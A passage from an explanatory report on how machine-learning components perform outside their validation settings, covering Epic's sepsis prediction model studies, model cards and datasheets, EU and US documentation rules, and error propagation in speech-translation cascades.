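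Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections patients already have on arrival than those that develop during a hospital stay. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis began in the emergency department. Michigan and Oregon supplied data only from large referral centres, where patients have more complicated illnesses and sepsis often begins later. These differences are consistent with the suggestion, but four sites are too few to separate the effect of infection type from that of everything else that differs between them.

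### A written limit and its cost

The last row of the table comes from an explicit input condition. Epic recommends ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if there is no result yet from a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, because those scores varied a lot in its internal tests. This recommendation is close to the declaration of limitation that the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted from equipment makers. Software can enforce the condition using only the time since arrival and whether a blood count is on record.

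Because of this condition, Wong and colleagues had to exclude everyone who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count, which was 9.8 percent of sepsis encounters at Emory and 30.1 percent in Michigan. The 60 percent sensitivity applies only to the rest. Of all sepsis encounters, the model caught about 54 percent at Emory (0.6 × 90.2) and 42 percent in Michigan (0.6 × 69.9).

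Those percentages depend on how quickly each hospital draws and analyses blood, so Epic could not have put them in its documentation, and each hospital has to work them out from its own records. Without the rule, the model would score the missing patients, but Epic considers those scores unreliable. The rule is useful, but it covers only one weakness, which Epic found in its own tests. Among the inputs that the rule allows, the AUROC still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92.

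### Why the same model does better or worse

Clinicians call the distribution of patient characteristics the case mix, and a change in it is a form of covariate shift. Such a change affects the AUROC even if the model is equally sound for every kind of patient, because similar patients are harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of 104 models for heart and vascular disease, in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for the more uniform patients in the external data raised it to 0.68, so case mix explained about a third of the loss.

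Case mix also varies within a hospital. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues silently ran a locally trained version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) found that 95 percent of clinical variables were statistically associated with sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, but only 38 percent in its intensive care unit. The machine-learning models in that study still stayed fairly stable across departments, more so than scores with fixed rules.

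#### Clinicians' decisions as inputs

Some inputs record what clinicians did as well as the patient's condition. Version 1 of the sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model can score well by reflecting that suspicion.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. When they used every score up to discharge, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.87. With only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62. When they also removed scores from after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis), the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Early scores are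 based on less data, which may explain part of the fall.

An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published on its benefits for patients. That may be true, but a model that depends on clinicians' orders is likely to depend on local workflow. If one hospital orders blood cultures for almost every fever and another only for very sick patients, the same order means different things in the two records, which is an example of concept shift.

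Version 2 seems to have less of this problem. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss, although in their results the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate order.

#### Recording habits

Two clinicians can examine the same patient and enter different data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals examined 2,407 women with ovarian tumours. The share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20 percent across clinicians. A follow-up survey found that some clinicians asked about hormonal therapy more thoroughly than others, and that clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

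A clinical prediction model can perform worse at a hospital that records its inputs more accurately. If the model was trained on records in which clinicians seldom noted hormonal therapy, a "yes" might mostly have meant heavy or long-term use. At a hospital where all clinicians ask about it carefully, "yes" covers many more women, and the weight the model gives it may no longer be right.

#### Signatures of the hospital

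Image models can pick up on where a picture was taken. In the classic demonstration, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health. A neural network correctly identified which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9 percent of the time.

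Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia detector on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have scored 0.861. When tested on each hospital system separately, the detector scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It scored 0.815 at Indiana University, which supplied no training images, but this figure is uncertain because it is based on only 39 cases of pneumonia.

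The detector was therefore about as good in Indiana as it had been within either of its home systems, and the figure of 0.931 was inflated. To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source. Internal and external results were consistent when the rates were equal, but a tenfold difference raised the internal score without improving performance in Indiana. The blood test that compared older patients with healthy students had the same flaw, but here it was harder to see because the misleading signal was in the image pixels.

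#### What counts as sepsis

No single laboratory test can establish whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers infer it from records using one of several formal definitions. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions for 198,494 encounters against three of these definitions. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the most common definition in research and the one they had used to train the model. It was 0.94 under the definition the US government uses for hospital quality reporting, and 0.85 under the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance.

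The definitions ranked differently on positive predictive value. At a threshold meant to balance missed cases against false alarms, the value was 11.4 percent for Sepsis-3, 6.8 percent for the quality-reporting definition and 5.9 percent for the surveillance definition. The model had its highest AUROC on the rarest outcome, which occurred in only 1.2 percent of encounters.

Some of the gap between Epic's figures and everyone else's may come from different definitions of sepsis. A 2021 University of Michigan study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found an AUROC of 0.63 for version 1 and made the model's weaknesses widely known. But its co-author Karandeep Singh said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis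 differently. When Wong and colleagues ran version 1 in the background at their four sites, using the Sepsis-3 definition, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so at its best site it did as well as Epic had reported.

The formal definitions of sepsis may all fail to match what a doctor needs. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. A model that perfectly predicts Sepsis-3 onset an hour or two ahead would often alert them too late.

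### Can anyone call a model "validated"?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a clinical prediction model "validated", because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. A validation study tests the model in one place and period. Good results from dozens of places would be reassuring, but they would not guarantee good results in the next one. Using a model can also make it look less accurate, because when doctors act on a warning and prevent the event, the warning looks like a false alarm.

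de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, show how misleading one snapshot can be. Their model predicts recovery after a type of brain haemorrhage. They had data from 14 studies, and repeatedly fitted the model on 13 of them and tested it on the one left out. The average AUROC was 0.74, but single results ran from 0.52 to 0.84. A team with access to only one of those datasets might have called the model excellent or useless.

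Two months before Van Calster and colleagues published, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues made a similar diagnosis in *Targeted validation* (2022) but drew a more practical conclusion. They argued that a model can be valid only for a particular population and setting, so researchers should decide where they want to use it and then test it on data that match. Their example is a model for diagnosing heart attacks, developed at a Manchester hospital. If only that hospital will use the model, a careful internal validation there may be enough, and results from Australia add little. If a London hospital wants to use it, researchers have to test it on data from London.

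If London has no suitable data, there is what Sperrin and colleagues call a validation gap. They recommend describing how the two groups of patients differ and, where possible, reweighting the available results, as one could reweight the pedestrian detector's day and night scores for the depot. There is always a gap in time because a hospital can use a model only after testing it.

In *All models are local*, Youssef and colleagues (2023) propose replacing external validation with local validation that each site repeats regularly. They point out that good results at other hospitals guarantee neither good results at a new one nor any clinical benefit.

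The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local study before a hospital adopts a model, followed by monitoring and updating. Targeted validation is clearly more useful to an integrator, because it concerns R(Q) for a particular Q. Studies across many sites show a supplier how much results are likely to vary among its customers. They also help a hospital that can't run its own study, provided the hospital considers the whole range of results and not just the average.

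### What local tuning leaves unsettled

If performance depends on the site, it makes sense to tune the model to each site, as Patel and colleagues recommend and Epic now offers. Version 2 has better results than version 1, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from tuning, because Wong and colleagues had no untuned copy for comparison and the two versions differ in other ways.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest thing to a comparison, because it evaluated the untuned version at three Boston-area hospitals. Across 31,951 hospitalisations, the model had an AUROC of 0.86, higher than at two of the four tuned sites, which suggests that tuning adds little. But only 14.5 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, at a sensitivity of 62 percent. For Emory's tuned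 copy, the figure was 25 percent at nearly the same sensitivity, with sepsis about as common. The hospitals, patients and methods all differ, so neither comparison is strong evidence about the effect of tuning. Measuring that effect would take a study that runs both versions on the same patients, and none of these did.

Tuttle and colleagues also show that measured performance depends heavily on the unit of analysis. The figure of 0.86 comes from one score per hospitalisation. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest of the entire stay. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues tested, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62 and only 4 percent of alerts were right. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for single predictions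 from their locally trained model, also looking eight hours ahead. Tuttle and colleagues used a harder test, comparing patients at the same point in their stay and averaging the results, so the difference cannot simply be credited to local training.

Small hospitals may not have enough data to tune a model. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. The two smallest hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months, and only 102 of those involved sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. At that rate, either hospital would need about three years to collect 35,000 encounters, and by then the oldest records might reflect different patients or practices. Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by training one model on about 250,000 encounters from the whole group, but that model is tuned to the group's average rather than to its smallest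 hospitals.

Tuning on local records also fits the model to local practice, including any link between doctors' orders and the diagnosis. This can raise its score without making it more useful, and the tuning may become outdated when the hospital's routines change. Once the model is in use, its alerts influence which patients get cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so they affect the data used for the next training and validation. Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the switch to version 2. They found no significant change, but all four sites had already been using alerts from version 1.

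Every tuned copy is a different model, so a validation at Emory is weaker evidence about the copy in Michigan than if both hospitals ran the same model. Sperrin and colleagues warn that a large family of tailored models would be hard to maintain and track. Each copy needs its own validation after every update, and a hospital must either pay for that work or use the updated copy without validating it.

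Whether any of this helps patients is still unclear. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths or other outcomes, and Dutta and colleagues kept their model's scores hidden from clinicians. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that links an Epic sepsis model to better survival. It found 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts, but it compared periods before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alerts led staff to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among patients with a sepsis code would have fallen even if the alerts had prevented no deaths.

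## Do model cards and datasheets say where a model was validated?

A hospital choosing a model depends largely on the supplier's documentation. Around 2018, researchers proposed several standard forms for describing datasets and trained models to the people who reuse them. The two best known, datasheets and model cards, have each been cited more than 2,000 times, according to Peng and colleagues.

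### What the forms cover

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, were concerned about developers who build language technology with data from one population and use it on another. Their data statement describes which texts or speech a collection includes and why, and identifies the language variety with a standard tag and a prose description. It also covers the speakers, the annotators, the situation in which people spoke or wrote, and the quality of any recordings. Kästner's transcription company could have learned from such a statement which varieties of English its training recordings contained.

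*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from the electronics industry, where each component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Its datasheet is for datasets of any kind and has more than fifty questions, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists several that are relevant to inputs, such as what types of instances the dataset contains, whether it is complete or a sample of a larger set, and whether it identifies subpopulations. An accurate datasheet for the start-up's blood samples would have shown that they came from sick older men and healthy students, and a careful reader might have noticed that other groups were missing.

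Model cards and datasheets consist mostly of prose. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* also describes the Dataset Nutrition Label, which gives numbers, including the joint distribution of variables. These numbers could reveal that a dataset lacks some combination of age and weight, but they cover only recorded variables. For images, those variables could include the camera and the time of day but are unlikely to include the pixels.

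Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a record of one or two pages for each trained model. Five of its nine sections are especially relevant to inputs:

- Intended use includes uses that are out of scope. Two of the examples are limits that software could check: no texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and black-and-white images only.
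- Factors are conditions that may affect performance. They include groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and surroundings such as light and humidity. The supplier lists the factors that probably matter and those it has tested, and explains any difference.
- Evaluation data covers the datasets used for testing, the reasons for choosing them and any preprocessing.
- Training data should have the same detail. If the data are proprietary, the supplier should at least give their distribution over groups.
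- Quantitative analyses give results for each tested factor and for combinations of factors.

A datasheet or data statement describes the data, while a model card describes the model and its intended use. An integrator needs both, because the card names the test dataset and the dataset's own documentation should explain where it came from. None of the card's standard prompts directly covers the place and years of the test data, or how common each answer was (its prevalence). A supplier can fill in the whole card conscientiously and still leave out the prevalence, which an integrator needs to work out how many alerts will be false.

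The separate lists of relevant and tested factors are probably the most useful part of the design. Mitchell and colleagues' card for a smile detector lists age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant, but has results only for age and gender, because the photographs had no labels for the rest. If the pedestrian detector's card listed fog as relevant but untested, the integrator would know that the detector's makers hadn't overlooked it.

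### Rewriting a card entry so that a hospital can test it

Suppose a card for a pneumonia detector says "trained on chest X-rays from several hospitals; not for clinical use". An integrator can learn very little from this. "Several hospitals" could mean three departments in one city. The disclaimer may mean that no regulator has approved the detector, that nobody has tested it on patients, or that it performed poorly when tested on them.

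With invented figures, a version that a hospital could test might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and version | Version 2.1 flags signs of pneumonia; two radiologists agreed on each reference answer |
| Training data | 90,000 images from hospitals A, B and C, 2018–2022 |
| Test data | 10,000 images, one per patient, from hospital D, 2023; none used in development |
| Devices in the test | Fixed units from two named makers (8,000 images); portable bedside units from one (2,000 images) |
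| Ages in the test | 18–95, with 4% of patients over 85 |
| Prevalence in the test | Fixed units 5%; portable units 20% |
| Results on fixed units | Flags 85% of pneumonia cases and 10% of other images |
| Results on portable units | Flags 75% of pneumonia cases and 20% of other images |
| Tested and found unsuitable | Phone photographs of a screen |
| Never tested | Patients under 18; units from other makers |

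An outpatient clinic that uses the same fixed units can now estimate its false alarms. If 1 percent of its patients have pneumonia, 10,000 images include 100 cases. The detector should flag 85 of them, along with 990 of the other 9,900 images, so about one flag in thirteen would be right. On the fixed units at hospital D, almost one flag in three was right (340 of 1,100). The clinic might decide from this estimate alone that the detector isn't worth buying.

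An intensive care unit with portable machines can check the 75 percent figure by running the detector on 200 confirmed cases from its own archive. If the figure holds there, the detector should flag about 150 of them. If it flags fewer than about 135, chance variation in the two samples can't easily explain the shortfall, and the hospital has good reason to think that the supplier's figure doesn't hold in that unit.

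The entry separates conditions that the supplier tested and found unsuitable from those it never tested, because an integrator should respond to them differently. The integrator should reject the phone photographs but could run its own test for another maker's units. The entry also names a version, because a card for one version can mislead users of another. Mitchell and colleagues' second sample card covers software that scores how toxic a comment is. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated them much more evenly.

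Even so, the table describes performance at only one outside hospital. A hospital that resembles hospital D on every line of the table may still differ in a way that nobody thought to list.

### How much do suppliers fill in?

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a trained model with a card. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 of these cards. Most models with substantial downloads had a card, but suppliers filled in the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often. They filled in the training section most consistently. The cards often discussed data at length, sometimes more than the model itself, so they mainly lacked information about testing.

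*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards in more detail. More than 90 percent included evaluation metrics, while roughly 60 percent covered out-of-scope use. This looks better than the 2024 results, but the sample is small, and a metric alone reveals little about validation. If a card gives only "accuracy: 94 percent", an integrator can't tell which images the supplier tested the model on.

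A much larger study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), covered about 97,900 Hugging Face models. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a system. The study counted how many models had each field:

| Field | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Hyperparameters (training settings) | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
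| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Metric | 0% |

The zeros are unlikely to describe the cards accurately, since *AI Transparency Atlas* found metrics in nearly all of its sample. The extraction tool probably missed information that suppliers had written as ordinary text. For an integrator who assembles a system with automated tools, the effect is much the same as if the information were absent, because the tools return an empty field. The low figures for limitations may partly have the same cause, so they are weak evidence about what suppliers wrote.

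These two newer studies have no field or category for whether the test data came from a different place or population than the training data. The studies show that information about limits is often missing, but not how often cards state where a model was validated. To find that out, someone would have to read a sample of cards and check each one for it. Popular models on a public website may also differ a lot from commercial components, whose documentation buyers often see only under contract.

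### From prose to comparisons

Prose is hard to compare automatically, even when it is complete. *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021), from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, addresses this problem. Data scientists, software engineers and operations staff usually build these systems together, and a mismatch arises when one group makes a wrong assumption about another's part. The researchers collected examples in interviews with practitioners and checked them in a survey. People in different roles disagreed about which mismatches mattered most, which may help explain why important information doesn't get passed on.

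The mismatches fell into seven kinds, according to what the wrong assumption was about:

- the task and purpose of the model
- the raw data from which someone prepared the training data
- the training data
- the trained model
- the environment in which engineers integrate and test it
- the environment in which it runs
- the data it receives in operation

On this scheme, the Ariane accident was partly a mismatch over operating data.

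The researchers proposed giving each part of the system a descriptor, which is a machine-readable list of attributes. They planned to write each mismatch as a formula over those attributes so that a program could check for it. They sketched three types of formula. The first adds two attributes and compares the sum with a third attribute, which could reveal that two components together need more memory than the machine has. The second checks whether two attributes are equal, which could catch a switch from kilograms to pounds. The third is a chi-square test of whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance.

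The chi-square test is the most interesting of these, because it deals with frequencies as well as ranges. Suppose 20 percent of the pneumonia detector's test images came from portable units, and a hospital supplies 500 of its own, of which 350 are portable. At the supplier's rate, the hospital would have 100 portable and 400 fixed images. The statistic is the sum, over both types, of the squared difference between actual and expected counts, divided by the expected count:

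(350 − 100)² / 100 + (150 − 400)² / 400 = 625 + 156 = 781

Values above 3.8 indicate a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 percent level, so a program would report a clear mismatch even if nobody had read the card.

The test measures how sure one can be that a difference exists, which is a poor guide to whether the difference matters. With 100,000 images, a rise in the portable share from 20 to 20.5 percent gives a statistic of about 16, although it would barely affect the detector's accuracy. The program also compares only attributes that both sides have recorded. In 2021 the formulas were still a plan with placeholder attributes. They also depend on suppliers filling in structured fields, and the Hugging Face figures suggest that suppliers often don't. Work on exchanging operating conditions between companies has since gone further in road vehicles.

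### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires much of the information in a model card to be documented for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants, or because it is part of a product already covered by EU safety law. General-purpose models have separate documentation duties.

Article 13 requires the provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its name, to supply instructions for use. These must state the level of accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data. Article 11 and Annex IV require more detailed technical documentation, mainly for the authorities, including datasheets on the origin and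 main characteristics of the training data and information about the validation and test data.

Article 25 requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model, so this duty would not apply to many of the models on Hugging Face. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

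Articles 13 and 26 together resemble what the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted, because the supplier must state limits and the user must look at its own inputs. But "where appropriate" leaves the supplier a lot of discretion, and a user can't judge whether data are "sufficiently representative" without a fairly exact description of what the data should represent.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment adopted in May 2026, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

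One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rules, so the missing standards will probably determine in practice how exact a specification for input data has to be. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, wrote that Brussels had only given itself more time. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, so she is unlikely to welcome longer forms.

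### The American rule and its removal

The United States had a narrower requirement that came closer to making developers say where a model was validated. It covered federally certified software for electronic health records, which hospitals need to take part in some Medicare programmes. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. From January 2025, developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, that they supplied with the software.

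The attributes included the intended patients, uses to avoid, the criteria for including patients in the training data, and how relevant those data were to the intended setting. For external validation, the developer had to describe the clinical setting or source of the data, who did the testing, and how representative the patients were. If this information was unavailable, the software had to indicate that. A hospital could therefore see whether the supplier had an external validation to report, which can easily be unclear from a free-form card.

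In December 2025 the agency responsible, ASTP/ONC (2025), proposed removing all the source attributes and developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. It argued that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. It also had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at an attribute, or that the requirement had led any hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. The proposal also cited President Trump's executive order of January 2025 on removing barriers to AI leadership.

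The California Attorney General (2026) opposed the change in a letter that compared the attributes to a nutrition label. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a blog post on the final rule, reports that a large majority of commenters on this part of the proposal also opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers of the attributes were hospital governance, procurement and safety teams, which decide whether to install a tool, not bedside clinicians.

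The agency acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement anyway. It argued that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms fell to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. *Nonalgorithmic* counters that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The agency cut only 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, instead of the 34 it had proposed, but it still removed this requirement. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress, confirms that the rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. After that, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in its contract, and a large hospital group can insist on them more easily than a small hospital can.

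### Does anyone act on the documents?

The agency's argument amounts to the usual objection to model cards, that they are prose nobody reads or checks. Mitchell and colleagues partly conceded this, writing that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing.

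Defenders reply that a form with fixed fields makes omissions visible. Readers of the smile detector's card can indeed see that nobody measured the effect of lighting. Omissions are less visible on Hugging Face, where suppliers can drop a field altogether. An empty field also has no effect unless a reader acts on it, just as the written justification in the Ariane documentation had none.

There is little evidence either way on whether model cards change behaviour. *What's documented in AI?* added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate association with more weekly downloads. This suggests that some people notice cards. But a good card should also lead integrators to reject a model that can't handle their inputs, so a rise in downloads doesn't show that people chose more suitable models.

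The American agency's lack of evidence does not strongly suggest that the cards are useless either. The requirement had been in force for less than a year when the agency made the remark, and a hospital that rejected a tool after reading its attributes had no particular reason to publicize it. The commenters are probably right about who the readers are. A procurement team that reads a card once, before signing a contract, could prevent more harm than many clinicians who might open it during a shift, but that one reading would barely show up in the software's usage records.

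Researchers could learn more about this from an experiment than from further counts of completed fields. They could give some procurement teams the vague entry for the pneumonia detector and others the detailed one, then record how many teams in each group ask for a local test and how many buy the detector for a children's ward.

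## Do errors grow along a chain of speech and language models?

The learned components discussed so far take their inputs from cameras, medical records and X-ray machines. Often, though, the input comes from another learned component, and the upstream model's mistakes become part of the downstream model's input.

Spoken translation is a well-studied case. A speech recogniser transcribes a recording, and a translation model, usually trained on clean written text, translates the transcript. If the output has to be speech, a third model converts the translation to speech. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) describes this three-stage chain as the historical baseline and still competitive. Engineers call a chain of separately trained models a cascade. The alternative is an end-to-end model, which developers train as a whole to translate recordings.

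### Three errors on their way through

In *Cascade versus Direct Speech Translation*, Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues (2021) ran a cascade and an end-to-end model on TED talks and collected the systems' mistakes. When one speaker said "I think, like her", the cascade's Italian translation was "Penso che, come qui" ("I think, like here"). The recogniser had apparently transcribed "her" as "here", which the translation model then translated correctly.

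Another speaker said "to the er- euh Egyptian government". The cascade's German translation meant "the eruptive government", apparently because the hesitation had merged with the next word.

The translation model in this cascade also received its text without punctuation, so "Photos like this: construction going on" came out in Italian as "photos like this construction". A missing full stop can do more harm. Without punctuation, "They left. Two days later the house burned down." becomes "they left two days later the house burned down". A translation model could easily translate this as saying that they left two days later, whereas anyone listening would have noticed the pause after "left".

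These examples show two different problems, lost information and mismatch. To tell them apart, we can ask whether a careful person with only the transcript could have translated it correctly. The burning house is a case of lost information, because the pause is gone and both readings are grammatical, so nobody could be sure which was meant. But a person who read about an "eruptive government" would suspect a transcription error and might guess the right word from the rest of the talk. A translation model could learn to do the same, but not from clean written text, where such errors hardly occur. This second problem is mismatch, an ordinary distribution shift between the text used in training and the text the model is given in use.

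Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives a formula for the lost information. Let A be the recording, T the transcript and Y the right answer for some task. The mutual information I(A; Y) measures how much the recording reveals about the answer. The loss is then:

I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

This loss can't be negative, since the recogniser produces T from A alone. It is close to zero if the task is to name the topic of a news item, and larger if the task is to detect sarcasm. Retraining the downstream model can reduce the mismatch but not the loss.

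Tone is the most obvious loss. *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Ward, de Korte and colleagues, 2026) tested how well systems carry over what a speaker is trying to convey. The best system scored 1.2 points below human performance on a 5-point scale.

### What the product rule assumes

A common rule of thumb multiplies the accuracies of the stages. If three stages are each right 95 percent of the time, the chain is right 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 of the time, or about 86 percent. The rule assumes that:

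- stages fail independently of one another
- no stage ever produces the right output from a wrong input
- each stage is as accurate on upstream output as on its own test data.

If the three stages don't fail independently, the chain's accuracy can be well above the product of the stage accuracies but only slightly below it. The product is about 86 percent. The chain is right 85 percent of the time if the stages always fail on different inputs, and 95 percent of the time if they always fail on the same inputs. Failures probably coincide quite often, because a mumbled, rambling sentence is hard both to transcribe and to translate.

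Repair helps too. Suppose that a stage gets the right output from a share r of its wrong inputs. If a share x of its inputs is right, the share of right outputs is:

0.95x + r(1 − x)

If the later stages repair 60 percent of the upstream errors (r = 0.6), accuracy falls from 95 percent after the first stage to 93.3 percent after the second and 92.6 percent after the third. Mismatch between stages makes accuracy fall faster. If the second and third stages are right on only 88 percent of correct upstream outputs and repair no errors, the chain's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.88, or 74 percent.

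Accuracy also depends on whether it is measured by word or by sentence. The recogniser in *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) had a word error rate of 7.4 percent on recorded talks, meaning it got wrong, left out or added about 7 words for every 100 spoken. If those errors were spread at random, only about a fifth of 20-word sentences would be transcribed without errors (0.926 to the power of 20 is 0.21). By the product rule, at most about a fifth of the translated sentences could then be right.

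Measured losses are much smaller. *Simultaneous Translation with Offline Speech and LLM Models in CUNI Submission* (2025) compared real recogniser output with a perfect transcript as input for English–German translation of conference talks. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, was 38.5 with the recogniser output and 39.8 with the perfect transcript, so most recognition errors in those talks must have been harmless or repairable.

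Billa found something similar when a language model answered questions about transcripts. Replacing the recogniser with one about a sixth of its size left accuracy on news topics at 85.0 percent and lowered it on common-sense questions from 79.3 to 78.7 percent. But an error in an important word can still change the answer. In one question, the recogniser turned "a mountie" into "Amante", which removed the clue that the answer was in Canada, and the system chose New York instead of Toronto.

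Recognition errors do serious harm to the final output when the recogniser is used outside the conditions in which it works reliably. Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing to Translate*, paired several recognisers with the same language model, Aya, which translated the transcripts. On clean speech, translation quality was 93.2 out of 100 with both Whisper and Seamless as the recogniser. On YouTube clips with background noise, it was 66.2 with Whisper and 36.6 with Seamless. An integrator who tested only on clean speech would have missed this difference.

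### Repairs inside a cascade

#### Passing on several hypotheses

A recogniser scores many possible transcripts and normally passes on only the best one. It can instead pass on an n-best list, which contains the n highest-scoring transcripts, or a lattice, a graph in which alternative words branch off and rejoin. If ten places in an utterance each have two candidate words, there are 1,024 possible transcripts, but a lattice stores them all with 20 words. If both "her" and "here" reach the downstream model, it can pick the one that suits the sentence.

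The International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) runs a yearly evaluation campaign in which teams translate the same recordings. *Findings of the IWSLT 2024 Evaluation Campaign* (Ahmad, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) that used a large language model to produce a single transcript from an n-best list. A year later, KIT used a language model to merge the outputs of several recognisers (Koneru, Züfle and colleagues, 2025, *KIT’s Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025*).

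The experiment with the perfect transcript suggests that such methods could have gained at most about 1.4 BLEU points on those conference talks by choosing better words. Difficult recordings leave more room for improvement, but the right words may not be among the alternatives. KIT's 2024 entry also used a language model to polish the finished translation, but the team skipped this step for television series because it worked less well when recognition was poor.

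#### Training on recogniser output

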